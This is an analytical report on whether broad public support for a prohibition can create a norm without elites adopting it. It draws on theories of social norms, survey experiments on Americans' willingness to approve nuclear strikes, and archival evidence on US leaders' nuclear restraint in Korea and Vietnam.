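# Whether mass public support for a ban can found a norm without elite uptake

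## What a norm is, and who has to hold it

A norm is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and disapprove of breaking. Two prohibitions on dangerous technologies fit this definition awkwardly. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a common explanation is that a norm forbids it. Yet many Americans approve of a nuclear strike in survey experiments, which put randomly varied scenarios to members of the public, so the prohibition seems to hold without the public's support. By contrast, polls find majorities of Americans against building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, but no government appears to have banned it and companies are still trying to build it. Whether a majority can found a norm alone depends a good deal on what counts as a norm and whose norm is meant.

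The claimed norm against using nuclear weapons is usually called a taboo, meaning a norm so strong that people rule out breaking it before they weigh costs and benefits. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a deliberational route to a decision, in which a person works through the options and their consequences, and a heuristic route, in which a cue in the situation calls up a stored rule that the person follows without much thought. Bicchieri thinks people follow many norms heuristically, but she expects them to deliberate when they are answerable for the choice or when the consequences are grave and long-lasting. Both conditions apply to a president considering a nuclear strike, so a nuclear taboo would have to hold in a situation where people tend to weigh costs and benefits.

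### What a poll measures

When a poll finds that most people oppose something, it is easy to confuse their private attitudes with a shared expectation, a practice or a law. An attitude is what a person thinks ought to happen. A shared expectation is what people believe others will do and what they believe others demand of them. A practice is what people regularly do, and a law is a formal rule backed by officials and penalties. Asking a sample of adults whether the government should forbid X measures only their attitudes.

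People's personal attitudes can easily differ from the norms they live under. Bicchieri imagines a country where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, but where bribery is widespread and tolerated. She argues that knowing a citizen condemns bribes is probably not enough to predict whether he will pay one when the chance comes. People can also be wrong about each other's attitudes. She cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A survey of the landlords' own attitudes would have found unanimous tolerance, even though they believed half the trade was intolerant. This kind of error can also sustain an unpopular norm. A woman who dislikes wearing a veil may wear one because she takes other women's compliance as a sign of deep conviction,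 while they make the same mistake about her.

Practice is a poor guide to whether a prohibition is a norm, because people may refrain from an act for many reasons. Bicchieri holds that nobody can tell whether a prohibition explains the absence of an act without finding out what the people concerned believe and expect. So eighty years without a nuclear attack do not establish that there is a nuclear taboo. States could have held back because they feared retaliation, or because there were few occasions on which a nuclear weapon would have been useful.

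### Two definitions

Bicchieri's own definition is exact about expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of that type.
- They prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people need a further push: the belief that those others also want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

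She has in mind situations where interests conflict but everybody could gain from restraint, and she models them as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Anyone who cares only about the money defects, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm-follower ranks the outcomes differently: mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third, and being the only cooperator last. A norm-follower therefore cooperates when she expects cooperation and defects when she expects defection, so her behavior can change with the people around her even though her values stay the same.

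A norm can therefore exist, as Bicchieri says, even when no one currently follows it, because enough people may be ready to follow it if they came to expect others to do the same. A large majority for a ban might look like a dormant norm of this sort if the respondents were the people choosing whether to follow the rule.

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood require less in their book *Explaining Norms* (2013). On their definition, as Henderson (2014) sets it out in a review of the book, a principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members hold normative attitudes corresponding to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion do. Normative attitudes include beliefs about what one must not do, expectations of the same kind, and readiness to blame. The definition does not require compliance. Brennan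 and his co-authors invent a people, the "Moldovans", who have a norm against urinating in public swimming pools because they mostly think it wrong and disapprove of anyone who does it, even though they do it themselves, guiltily. In another invented example, friends who meet regularly for lunch at Imelda's Inn have a practice but no norm, because they would hate to think that anyone felt obliged to come.

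Gerald Gaus doubts the method. Gaus (2014), in his own review of *Explaining Norms*, sees no reason why the way English speakers use the word "norm" should mark out what best explains behaviour. He defends Bicchieri's model on the ground that it yields surprising predictions which experiments support, even if it misses oddities like the Moldovans. For a question about whether anybody refrains from building or using something, he seems right. But the looser definition is useful here because it describes what a big, well-publicised majority could create unaided. If most Americans thought it wrong to build superintelligence, and most knew that most thought so, Americans would have a norm against it from that day on, whatever the laboratories were doing. (Even this asks for more than a poll normally delivers. A respondent can favour a ban as sensible policy without being disposed to blame anyone.)

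### Seventy townspeople and three firms

Suppose that in a town of 100 people, only the three who own drilling firms can pump water from the aquifer under the town. Seventy of the 100 disapprove of pumping it, and everyone knows this because the local paper printed the figure.

The town as a whole satisfies both of Brennan and his co-authors' conditions, so it has a norm, but the poll does not show whether the three owners have one. All three may belong to the thirty who do not mind. Or all three may be among the seventy and pump anyway, because each expects the other two to pump and does not want to be the only one holding back. Bicchieri's definition makes every norm relative to a population, so a rule can be a norm for one population and not for another.

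The other ninety-seven never face the choice, so their willingness to follow the rule restrains nobody. But they can punish the owners by boycotting the firms, shunning the owners in the street, or electing a council that passes a by-law. An owner who believes they will do this has a reason to hold back, of the kind covered by Bicchieri's clause on sanctions. Whether the owners hold back then depends on what they believe about the seventy and on how much the seventy care, since people who disapprove mildly and soon forget about it are not much of a threat. How much they care is usually called salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they say about it when asked.

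If the attitudes are swapped, the town resembles the nuclear case. Seventy people would welcome the water, but the three owners regard pumping it as unthinkable, so the aquifer stays full.

### Norms among states

Scholars of international relations usually take the group to be states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. Many norms never get past this stage. In the second, the cascade, states imitate each other out of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy, and their leaders' self-esteem. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

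Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade, when a critical mass of "relevant state actors" has adopted it. They think this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. In May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that their absence would compromise the norm's purpose. France and Britain counted as critical because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them did not. Not every critical state has to join, however, since the cascade went ahead without the United States.

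Adoption by states is thus part of the definition of success in this scheme. A prohibition with 80 percent support in every country but no government behind it would still be at the emergence stage, so citing the life cycle as proof that publics cannot found a norm without governments would be circular. The history of women's suffrage is better evidence. According to the quantitative work that Finnemore and Sikkink rely on, no country gave women the vote before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, while after 1930 countries did so with no domestic pressure at all. Domestic pressure mattered most at the start, and it came from organised minorities. The great majority of the world's women did not at first share the suffragists' view of their interests. Finnemore and Sikkink also mention campaigns that bypassed the state, such as one in which activists lobbied McDonald's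 directly over its clamshell sandwich containers.

### Officials and citizens

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished more sharply between what citizens and officials must do to sustain a rule. *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules* (Howarth and Stark, 2018) quotes the two conditions that he thought necessary and sufficient for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the valid rules of behaviour, and officials must accept, as common public standards, the rules that fix what counts as law, how it changes and who settles disputes about it. Citizens may obey from any motive, including fear, but officials must hold to these standards and criticise each other for lapses. Hart conceded that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", but held that it would still have a legal system.

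His claim covers the rules that identify law, and he did not say that officials must favour each particular prohibition. He also did not think that official acceptance matters everywhere. In the same chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he says that in a simple society with no officials, rules exist only if the members widely accept them as standards. Officials become indispensable once a society gives them the job of making and applying the law.

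Acceptance in Hart's sense does not require sincerity. It can rest on long-term self-interest, habit or the wish to do as others do, and Howarth and Stark read him as also counting a successful pretence of approval. They interviewed thirty serving and retired British officials, including senior civil servants, military officers and chief constables, and concluded that Hart's picture of officials united on the basic rules might well be inaccurate for modern Britain. A pilot study of this size cannot settle the question, but elites may turn out to hold several views of a prohibition rather than one.

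### Elites and elite uptake

In this report, elites are the people who decide whether the act happens or directly shape that decision: leaders, officials, legislators, company heads and senior experts. Wealth or fame alone does not make someone part of the elite. In the town, the elites are the three owners and, once people start discussing a by-law, the council.

Elite uptake is the adoption of a rule by those people. It comes in three grades, which differ in how much they prove.

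*Words* are the easiest evidence to produce, as when a leader endorses the rule or makes excuses for breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence of a norm. They argue that when the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. But Bicchieri points out that people also endorse norms in public and ignore them in private.

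*Binding commitments* are treaties, statutes and other undertakings that are hard to withdraw. They define what counts as a breach and give others a procedure for responding to one. Their weight depends on who makes them, since a state with no mines gives up nothing by signing a mine ban. They can also be widely broken, as in Bicchieri's example of a country where bribery is illegal but common.

*Conduct that requires a sacrifice* is the hardest to fake, as when a government forgoes a weapon that would have helped it or a company shelves a product that would have sold. It need not follow the other two, since leaders may give something up without having promised anything.

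A decision-maker's conduct is hard to interpret, because he may be holding back only for fear of the voters. Hart distinguishes between obeying a rule and accepting it. A minister who leaves a power station idle because opening it would lose him the next election is obeying. If he still leaves it idle when opening it would no longer threaten his re-election, or criticises a colleague for proposing to open it, he has begun to accept the rule. His conduct counts as uptake only from that point.

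### The question in testable form

Has mass support ever produced a lasting norm that decision-makers never adopted? Mass support means the share of the general public that backs a rule in a survey or a vote.

The question has a trivial answer on two readings. If only the public has to hold the norm, mass support is enough on Brennan and his co-authors' definition, which requires only that a majority disapprove of the act and know that a majority does. Mass support can't be enough if decision-makers have to hold the norm too, because their holding it is elite uptake. The reading worth testing, which lies between these two, is whether a public has ever kept its decision-makers from an act, year after year, while they obeyed the norm without accepting it.

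A positive case would need majority support that came before the restraint and plausibly caused it. The elites would need the means and some motive to go ahead, because otherwise the public could not be credited with their restraint. The restraint would have to outlast the campaign that won it, and preferably a change of government. Throughout, there would have to be no sustained endorsement or binding commitment by those who decide, and no restraint against their interests beyond what fear of the public explains. If a government gives way to a majority and then writes the ban into law, the public may deserve credit for the ban, but it will have founded the norm through elite uptake.

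## What survey experiments find about American approval of nuclear use

In an August 1945 poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Seventy years later, a poll commissioned by Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan found that only 46 percent called the bombing "the right thing to do" (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, noted in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) that many scholars and politicians took the decline as compelling evidence that a nuclear taboo had emerged. If they were right, the public would now oppose a president who wanted to repeat Truman's decision.

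The two polls asked slightly different questions, but a fall of 39 points is probably too large for wording to explain. A bigger problem is that respondents today lose nothing by disapproving. Truman had to choose between the bomb and an invasion of Japan that would probably have killed a great many American soldiers, and Sagan and Valentino objected that none of the polls had presented respondents with that choice. Someone who told a pollster in 2015 that Hiroshima was wrong may reject nuclear weapons on principle, or may just not have been thinking about the invasion.

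Survey experiments restore the context of an invasion by having respondents read an invented news story. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of the story, so any difference in the answers beyond sampling error must come from the difference between the versions.

### A bomb laboratory in Syria

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, ran the experiment that many later ones copy. Their story described an Al Qaeda atomic bomb laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. They randomly varied how effective each kind of strike would be and asked respondents which they preferred. In another version, the United States had already carried out the nuclear strike, the headline included a Red Cross estimate of 1,000 dead, and respondents said whether they approved.

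Suppose that both strikes are equally likely to destroy the laboratory. Anyone with even a slight dislike of nuclear weapons will choose the conventional one, so the choice cannot separate a mild distaste from a taboo. The revealing case is the one where the nuclear strike is more likely to work. A person with a taboo will go on refusing, however large the advantage. A person who merely counts their use as a cost will switch once the advantage is big enough. (Nobody who regards cannibalism as taboo asks how the meat compares with beef.)

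Press and his co-authors found that Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had an advantage over conventional ones in destroying the target. They concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and that this aversion has few characteristics of a taboo. Joshua Schwartz, who reviews this literature in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), reads the study as showing that a majority would approve of a nuclear strike that brought a military advantage.

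The people who still said no seemed to object mainly because an American strike would set a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies. This is also a way of weighing costs and benefits, only over a longer period. Someone who fears a precedent has no reason to hold back once she believes that other states will use nuclear weapons whatever America does. Bicchieri's norm-follower, by contrast, would hold back even in a one-time encounter if she expected the other side to hold back too.

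But a terrorist bomb factory is an unusually tempting target, and 1,000 deaths is a small number for a nuclear attack. Sagan and Valentino therefore designed a scenario closer to the atomic bombings of 1945, in which the target was a city.

### Hiroshima moved to Iran

In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans answered a survey about a hypothetical war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States imposes economic sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can order the army to march on Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or he can bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Some respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, others that it would kill 2 million, and others that a conventional air strike would kill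 100,000.

Sagan and Valentino asked two easily confused questions. The *preference* question was which option respondents would choose beforehand. The *approval* question was whether they would support the president's decision to bomb even if they had preferred another option. The results below come from *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* in The National Interest, the defence website War on the Rocks, and Sagan and Valentino's later exchange with their critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020).

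| Alternative to the invasion | Preferred the strike | Would support the president's decision to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike, 100,000 civilian deaths | 67% | at least 59% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilian deaths | 55.6% | just over 59% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilian deaths | 47.7% | just over 59% |

The top two rows differ only in the weapon, with the same number of dead in each. Preference for the strike was about 11 points lower when it used a nuclear bomb instead of conventional ones. That is probably the best available estimate of Americans' real but small aversion to the nuclear weapon itself, as opposed to what it does to a city.

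Raising the number of deaths twentyfold lowered preference for the strike by another 8 points but did not visibly change approval. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan told an audience the lack of any drop in approval was politically "very significant".

Press coverage mostly repeated, accurately, that 60 percent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 soldiers. Fewer than half of the respondents would have chosen that strike themselves. The difference of roughly 12 points comes from people who would rather have fought on but would back a president who dropped the bomb. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians instead, the gap was only about 4 points.

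Some people approve of a nuclear strike only once the president has ordered it. They may trust him to know more than they do, or feel that one supports the commander in a war. Either way, their opinion follows his decision, so it can't have held him back. The same deference would presumably help a president who refused to use the bomb. The approval figures are therefore much stronger evidence that the public would tolerate a strike than that it would demand one. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to be a serious check on a president considering nuclear weapons during a war.

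Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use the bomb. Women were at least as willing as men, which surprised the researchers because women are usually more dovish than men in polls about war. A large majority of those who favoured the strike said the Iranian people bore some responsibility for it because they had not overthrown their government.

### The same war, asked again in 2024

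The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues ran the Iran scenario again in September and October 2024, in fourteen parallel surveys with 2,957 American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues 2026, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*). They varied the number of American soldiers the ground war would kill: 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000. In one condition they gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. The nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the other half. They asked only about preference.

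With no American deaths mentioned, 13.8 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000. The share rose steadily with expected American deaths, reaching 50 percent at 40,000. For the strike that would kill 2 million, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than a fifth of respondents preferred to drop the bomb. Slovic and his co-authors had said in advance that such a rise would be evidence against a taboo, for the same reason that switching was in the Syrian scenario.

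But support for the nuclear strike was clearly lower than in 2015. At the original study's 20,000 American deaths, 55.6 percent preferred the smaller nuclear strike in 2015, while in 2024 it took twice as many deaths to bring the share to 50 percent. Across all the surveys, about 70 percent of choices were for the ground war. The samples differ too much to conclude that Americans have turned against nuclear use. Slovic and his co-authors asked for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 85 percent of their respondents had been to college. Only about 200 people read each version of the story, so every percentage has a margin of error of up to 7 points. Both studies predate the 2026 war with Iran, so all of these respondents were imagining a war of this kind.

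The study also helps explain why approval in 2015 hardly moved between 100,000 and 2 million deaths. People's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing, and no respondent in 2015 saw both numbers. Later in their survey, Slovic and his co-authors showed respondents the two nuclear strikes side by side. Among the people who had at first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6 to 5.1 percent. Most of those who abandoned it switched to the smaller bomb, and only 23 of them chose the ground war. So seeing a smaller number seems to greatly reduce Americans' willingness to kill 2 million people, but not their willingness to use a nuclear weapon at all.

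Support also varied greatly between people. Slovic and his colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and the view that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held at least five of the eight were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Among Republicans, 43.5 percent chose the smaller bomb, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats, but the shares were practically equal among the most punitive respondents in each party. The researchers infer that a punitive outlook explains most of the difference between the parties. This inference may be partly circular, since only 2.2 percent of Republicans scored low and the eight items include gun rights, abortion, Confederate monuments and closing the southern border, on which the parties already divide.

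Women chose a nuclear strike more often than men in all ten surveys that said it would prevent a stated number of American military deaths, ranging from 100 to 40,000. When the scenario did not mention military deaths, men chose the strike more often. The most likely explanation is that women cared more about saving the troops, although women who preferred the strike were also more likely than men to say their preference was slight.

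### Other publics and other attackers

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel similar questions. As Schwartz reads the results, the American pattern largely held in the other three countries, with majorities or near majorities approving of strikes by their own government that brought military advantages or saved their soldiers' lives. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, which is more reassuring than the Iran survey, where approval stayed flat. People who valued compatriots' lives far above foreigners', or who believed strongly in retribution, were more likely to approve.

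Schwartz asked instead whether it matters who drops the bomb. He ran four experiments in 2021, with between about 650 and 900 people in each:

- Americans read about a nuclear strike on an Islamic State bomb laboratory by the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan.
- Americans read the Iran scenario, with either the United States or Israel considering the strike.
- Indians read the laboratory story, with India, the United States or Pakistan as the attacker.
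- Americans read the laboratory story with the United States or Russia as the attacker, using either nuclear or conventional weapons.

Respondents were about as willing to approve of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner as of one by their own country, and about as likely to call it ethical. Schwartz had preregistered the opposite prediction. Respondents were less willing to approve when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner, but Schwartz judged support to be quite high whichever country attacked.

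Approval of a nuclear strike depended on which country carried it out, and so did approval of a conventional strike. If people were applying a rule against nuclear use, the attacker's country should make little difference, because such a rule ought to cover everyone. They seem to judge a nuclear attack much as they judge other attacks, partly by whose side the attacker is on.

Some surveys have found more resistance. Schwartz cites work by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco in which Russians disapproved more of a nuclear than of a conventional attack in a war with NATO. He also cites work by Lauren Sukin in which majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Schwartz thinks these are easy tests because the enemy in each case could strike back with nuclear weapons, and he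 seems right that they can't distinguish a moral objection from fear of retaliation. They do suggest that the high approval figures apply only to wars in which one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not.

### Does the story do the work?

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey with changed questions in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They called the original scenario an unrealistic hard case for the norm. They also thought it unrealistic to make respondents choose between a nuclear strike and a ground war with heavy American casualties, when a real president would have other options.

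Schwartz answers the complaint about hard cases by noting that terrorist groups and Iran are prominent American enemies and that both have sought nuclear weapons. He adds that a norm's strength shows only when people have something to gain by breaking it. Americans had little to gain by torturing prisoners before the attacks of September 2001, so their restraint until then was little evidence of a strong norm. This is a good defense of using hard cases to test whether a taboo exists, but a weaker defense of using them to estimate how often the public would back a nuclear strike, because wars like the one in the story may be rare.

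He accepts that the complaint about the two options is reasonable, and in his own version of the Iran scenario he also asked people to choose between a nuclear strike and withdrawing all soldiers. The 2024 surveys show that the list of options can affect support even when the war scenario stays the same. Among people who had first chosen between the ground war and a bomb that would kill 2 million, adding the smaller bomb raised total support for a nuclear strike from 27.6 to 40 percent. One respondent who took the smaller bomb called it "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first seen the smaller bomb, adding the larger one barely changed total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. An attractive peaceful option would presumably lower support, so these percentages don't predict what Americans would say in a crisis.

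The sensitivity to options is not evidence of a taboo. Of the nearly 1,500 people who started with the larger bomb, 169 first rejected it in favour of the ground war and then accepted the smaller one. A person with a taboo against nuclear weapons would have refused both, so these 169 apparently objected to the number of people the larger bomb would kill.

### Law and ethics

Carpenter and Montgomery also tested the effect of raising law and ethics in the survey, which the original article did not emphasize. Schwartz counts their study among several that reduced support for nuclear use, in their case by prompting people to think about ethical norms. Other researchers have lowered support with vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to civilians, information about environmental damage, or elite cues, which are signals from leaders or experts that people use to form their own opinions.

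This criticism has some force. If norms often depend on cues, as Bicchieri thinks, a news story about troops and military options may not bring to mind a norm that people hold. Still, readers of the story learn that a nuclear bomb will kill 100,000 civilians, and a norm that needs a stronger reminder than that is not much like a taboo. Schwartz also notes that none of these studies found an absolute prohibition, even with the reminder.

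In a real crisis people would hear arguments for a nuclear strike as well as against it, so Sagan and Valentino tested the two against each other in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025). According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, counter-arguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages. Legal and moral arguments reduced support much less than the warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. That warning still reduced support after people had read the reply to it.

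This agrees with what opponents of the strike on the Syrian laboratory had said twelve years earlier. The public has a durable reason to avoid nuclear use, and it is mainly prudential. Moral arguments could still matter, since they might be more effective coming from a respected general or senator than in a questionnaire. But then much of the restraint would come from the general or senator.

### Approval on moral grounds

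Press and his co-authors described the public as calculating and said people approve of using nuclear weapons when they are effective. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein disputed this in *Greater Goods* (2020). They found that support for nuclear use correlates with belief in retribution, loyalty to one's own group and deference to authority. They argue that many people who approve have moral reasons, even if a liberal who cares equally about all victims would not recognise those reasons as moral.

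In the 2024 surveys, about 70 percent of the people who chose the ground war both times considered their choice virtuous, as did about 65 percent of those who supported a nuclear strike. Some of the angriest comments came from people who chose the larger bomb, one of whom wrote that there were "no civilians" in a land like Iran. Many others wanted to protect the soldiers and thought it would be wrong to let them die.

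Rathbun and Stein's criticism corrects the explanation for the approval figures but doesn't lower the figures themselves. If anything, it suggests that the public is a less promising source of restraint. People who approve of a strike because they expect it to work may change their minds if they learn that it won't, but those who think their country owes it to its soldiers, or that the enemy deserves it, already hold a norm that favors the strike.

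### How many Americans could hold a taboo?

The surveys give a rough upper limit on the share of Americans who hold a taboo against nuclear use. Someone with the taboo would refuse the bomb in every scenario and would presumably not support a president who used it. In 2015, just over 59 percent said they would support such a president, so at most about 41 percent of Americans could have held the taboo. In 2024, half of the respondents still refused the smaller bomb when 40,000 American lives were at stake, so the limit for that sample is about 50 percent.

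The true number is probably a good deal lower, because people also refuse for other reasons. In 2015 a third of those offered the conventional strike turned it down too, so many of the refusals may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons in particular. In 2024 some respondents said they did not want to kill civilians by any means, and others feared that other countries would feel free to use their own bombs. Some of those who refused at 40,000 deaths might have agreed at 80,000.

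This evidence is hard to reconcile with a taboo shared by Americans in general, but it is compatible with a weaker norm. Disapproval by two-fifths of a country would be enough to meet the first half of Brennan and his co-authors' definition. The second half, that people know of each other's disapproval, remains open because the survey questions covered only what respondents themselves would choose, support or call ethical, not what they thought other Americans would say.

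The percentages also don't show how much the opponents care. A minority that would never forgive a president for using nuclear weapons might well deter him, even if most voters did not mind. Sagan and Valentino's view that the public would not seriously constrain a president assumes that no such minority exists or that he would ignore it. In the 2024 surveys, which measured how strongly people held their preferences, those who chose the ground war held to it fairly strongly when expected American deaths were 1,000 or fewer, and less strongly as expected deaths rose. Opponents of nuclear use were therefore least committed when expected deaths were highest, which is when a president would have most reason to consider it.

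## What is known about nuclear restraint among leaders and officials

If the American public would tolerate a nuclear strike, something else presumably explains the restraint since 1945. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that public support for nuclear use is high and easily changed, so non-use may depend on elite restraint. The political scientist Reid Pauly reasons similarly in *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a Belfer Center seminar outline, noting that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

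The case that leaders had a nuclear taboo rests on two doubtful steps. The argument is that leaders had the weapons, fought wars in which they could have used them, and would have been allowed to by the public, so only a taboo can explain why they did not. But the evidence that the public would have allowed a strike comes from surveys of the past fifteen years, whereas presidents considered nuclear strikes most seriously in the 1950s and 1960s. Leaders may also have held back for reasons other than a taboo. Finding out whether they had one requires looking at what they said when the choice came up, and at how people like them behave in wargames and surveys.

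### What would count as evidence

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, examined American decisions in the war against Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Persian Gulf War. She chose cases in which the United States had no need to fear nuclear retaliation and worked from declassified records, memoirs and interviews.

Tannenwald reasoned that if leaders were only calculating, they would talk about escalation, the number of bombs in stock and whether there were good targets. If there was a taboo, they would mention it. A leader might want to avoid other people's reactions, such as outrage among allies, or might say that using the bomb was simply wrong. Tannenwald calls the taboo "instrumental" when leaders follow it to avoid such reactions and "substantive" when they believe in it. This is close to Hart's distinction between obeying a rule and accepting it, since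 a president who gives up a nuclear strike because of the outcry it would cause is obeying a taboo that other people hold.

### Korea

In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. President Truman and his advisers discussed using atomic bombs on and off during the first year of the war and decided against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, argued that the United States had too few bombs to spare any from the defense of Europe, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that a bomb that failed to decide the battle would deter nobody afterwards. The State Department worried about opinion abroad. One official warned that even if an atomic strike achieved exactly what conventional bombing would, the world would react quite differently to it, because the bomb had the status of a "peculiar monster".

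Truman's own refusal to use nuclear weapons seems to have been partly moral. He recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, but also that he could not order a third world war, which is as much a prudent objection as a moral one. After the air force's largest conventional bomb barely scarred a dam on the Yalu River, its chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused. But in June 1952 American aircraft bombed hydroelectric plants on the Yalu with conventional weapons, so Truman was evidently not sparing that kind of target on principle.

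Much of the evidence for nuclear restraint among leaders comes from memoirs and later interviews, from a time when expressing horror of nuclear weapons improved a statesman's reputation. The US government did not have a full taboo against using them in April 1951, when it gave General Matthew Ridgway, its new commander in Korea, authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

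Moral discomfort may also have influenced the military advice. Tannenwald notes that officers tended to find targets in Korea if they favored using the bomb and none if they opposed it. Hardly anyone argued that there were excellent targets but that using the bomb would be wrong. She thinks inhibition may have shaped the officers' view of the targets, but they could just as easily have lost interest in the bomb because they saw nothing to drop it on.

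The records of President Eisenhower's National Security Council are better evidence, because they were made at the time and the speakers were trying to persuade only each other. The council discussed using atomic weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower thought they were cheaper than conventional weapons and wanted to decide on military grounds alone. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use them given the state of world opinion. That August, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons and then holding back out of concern for public opinion.

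These men did not share the taboo. They complained about it as a constraint imposed on them, which is strong evidence that other people held it. It is harder to know how far they would have obeyed it. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China, using weapons that included atomic ones, if the armistice talks broke down. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry it out. Tannenwald credits the taboo with preventing casual use of the bomb and so allowing more time, which seems a fair reading.

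### Vietnam

Some of the leaders who fought the Vietnam War seem to have accepted the rule. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first and that they had agreed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote that he would not have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly to stop a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Both positions contradicted official policy, which threatened first use.

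Documents from the time support them. In September 1967 the deputy to the national security adviser listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam, which he marked "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising President Johnson also called atomic weapons unthinkable, and the notes give no sign that they had discussed the matter. These two papers are about as close as documents can come to showing that people refused to consider the option at all.

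In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, unintentionally ran something like a survey experiment when he described several imaginary weapons to planners at the State Department. The planners unanimously opposed one that would explode over the battlefield and have only conventional effects on the target, even though the explosion was nuclear. They still opposed it when he moved the explosion to the United States. If they had been objecting to what nuclear weapons do to the people underneath, they should have found these versions easier to accept. They were plainly stricter than the members of the public who preferred a small nuclear bomb to a large one. However, Cohen was a disappointed advocate when he told this story in 1983, and he described the planners' objection as political, which may mean only that they feared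 bad publicity.

Calculation mattered in Vietnam too. Johnson's advisers worried that nuclear use could bring China into the war, although the Joint Chiefs rated the danger lower. The advisers also feared an outcry. When the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group in early 1968 to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, Washington closed it down for fear that the press would find out. At a conference in 1997, McNamara denied that world opinion had influenced the decision not to use nuclear weapons, saying their use was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds the denial implausible, given how much public opinion shaped the rest of the war.

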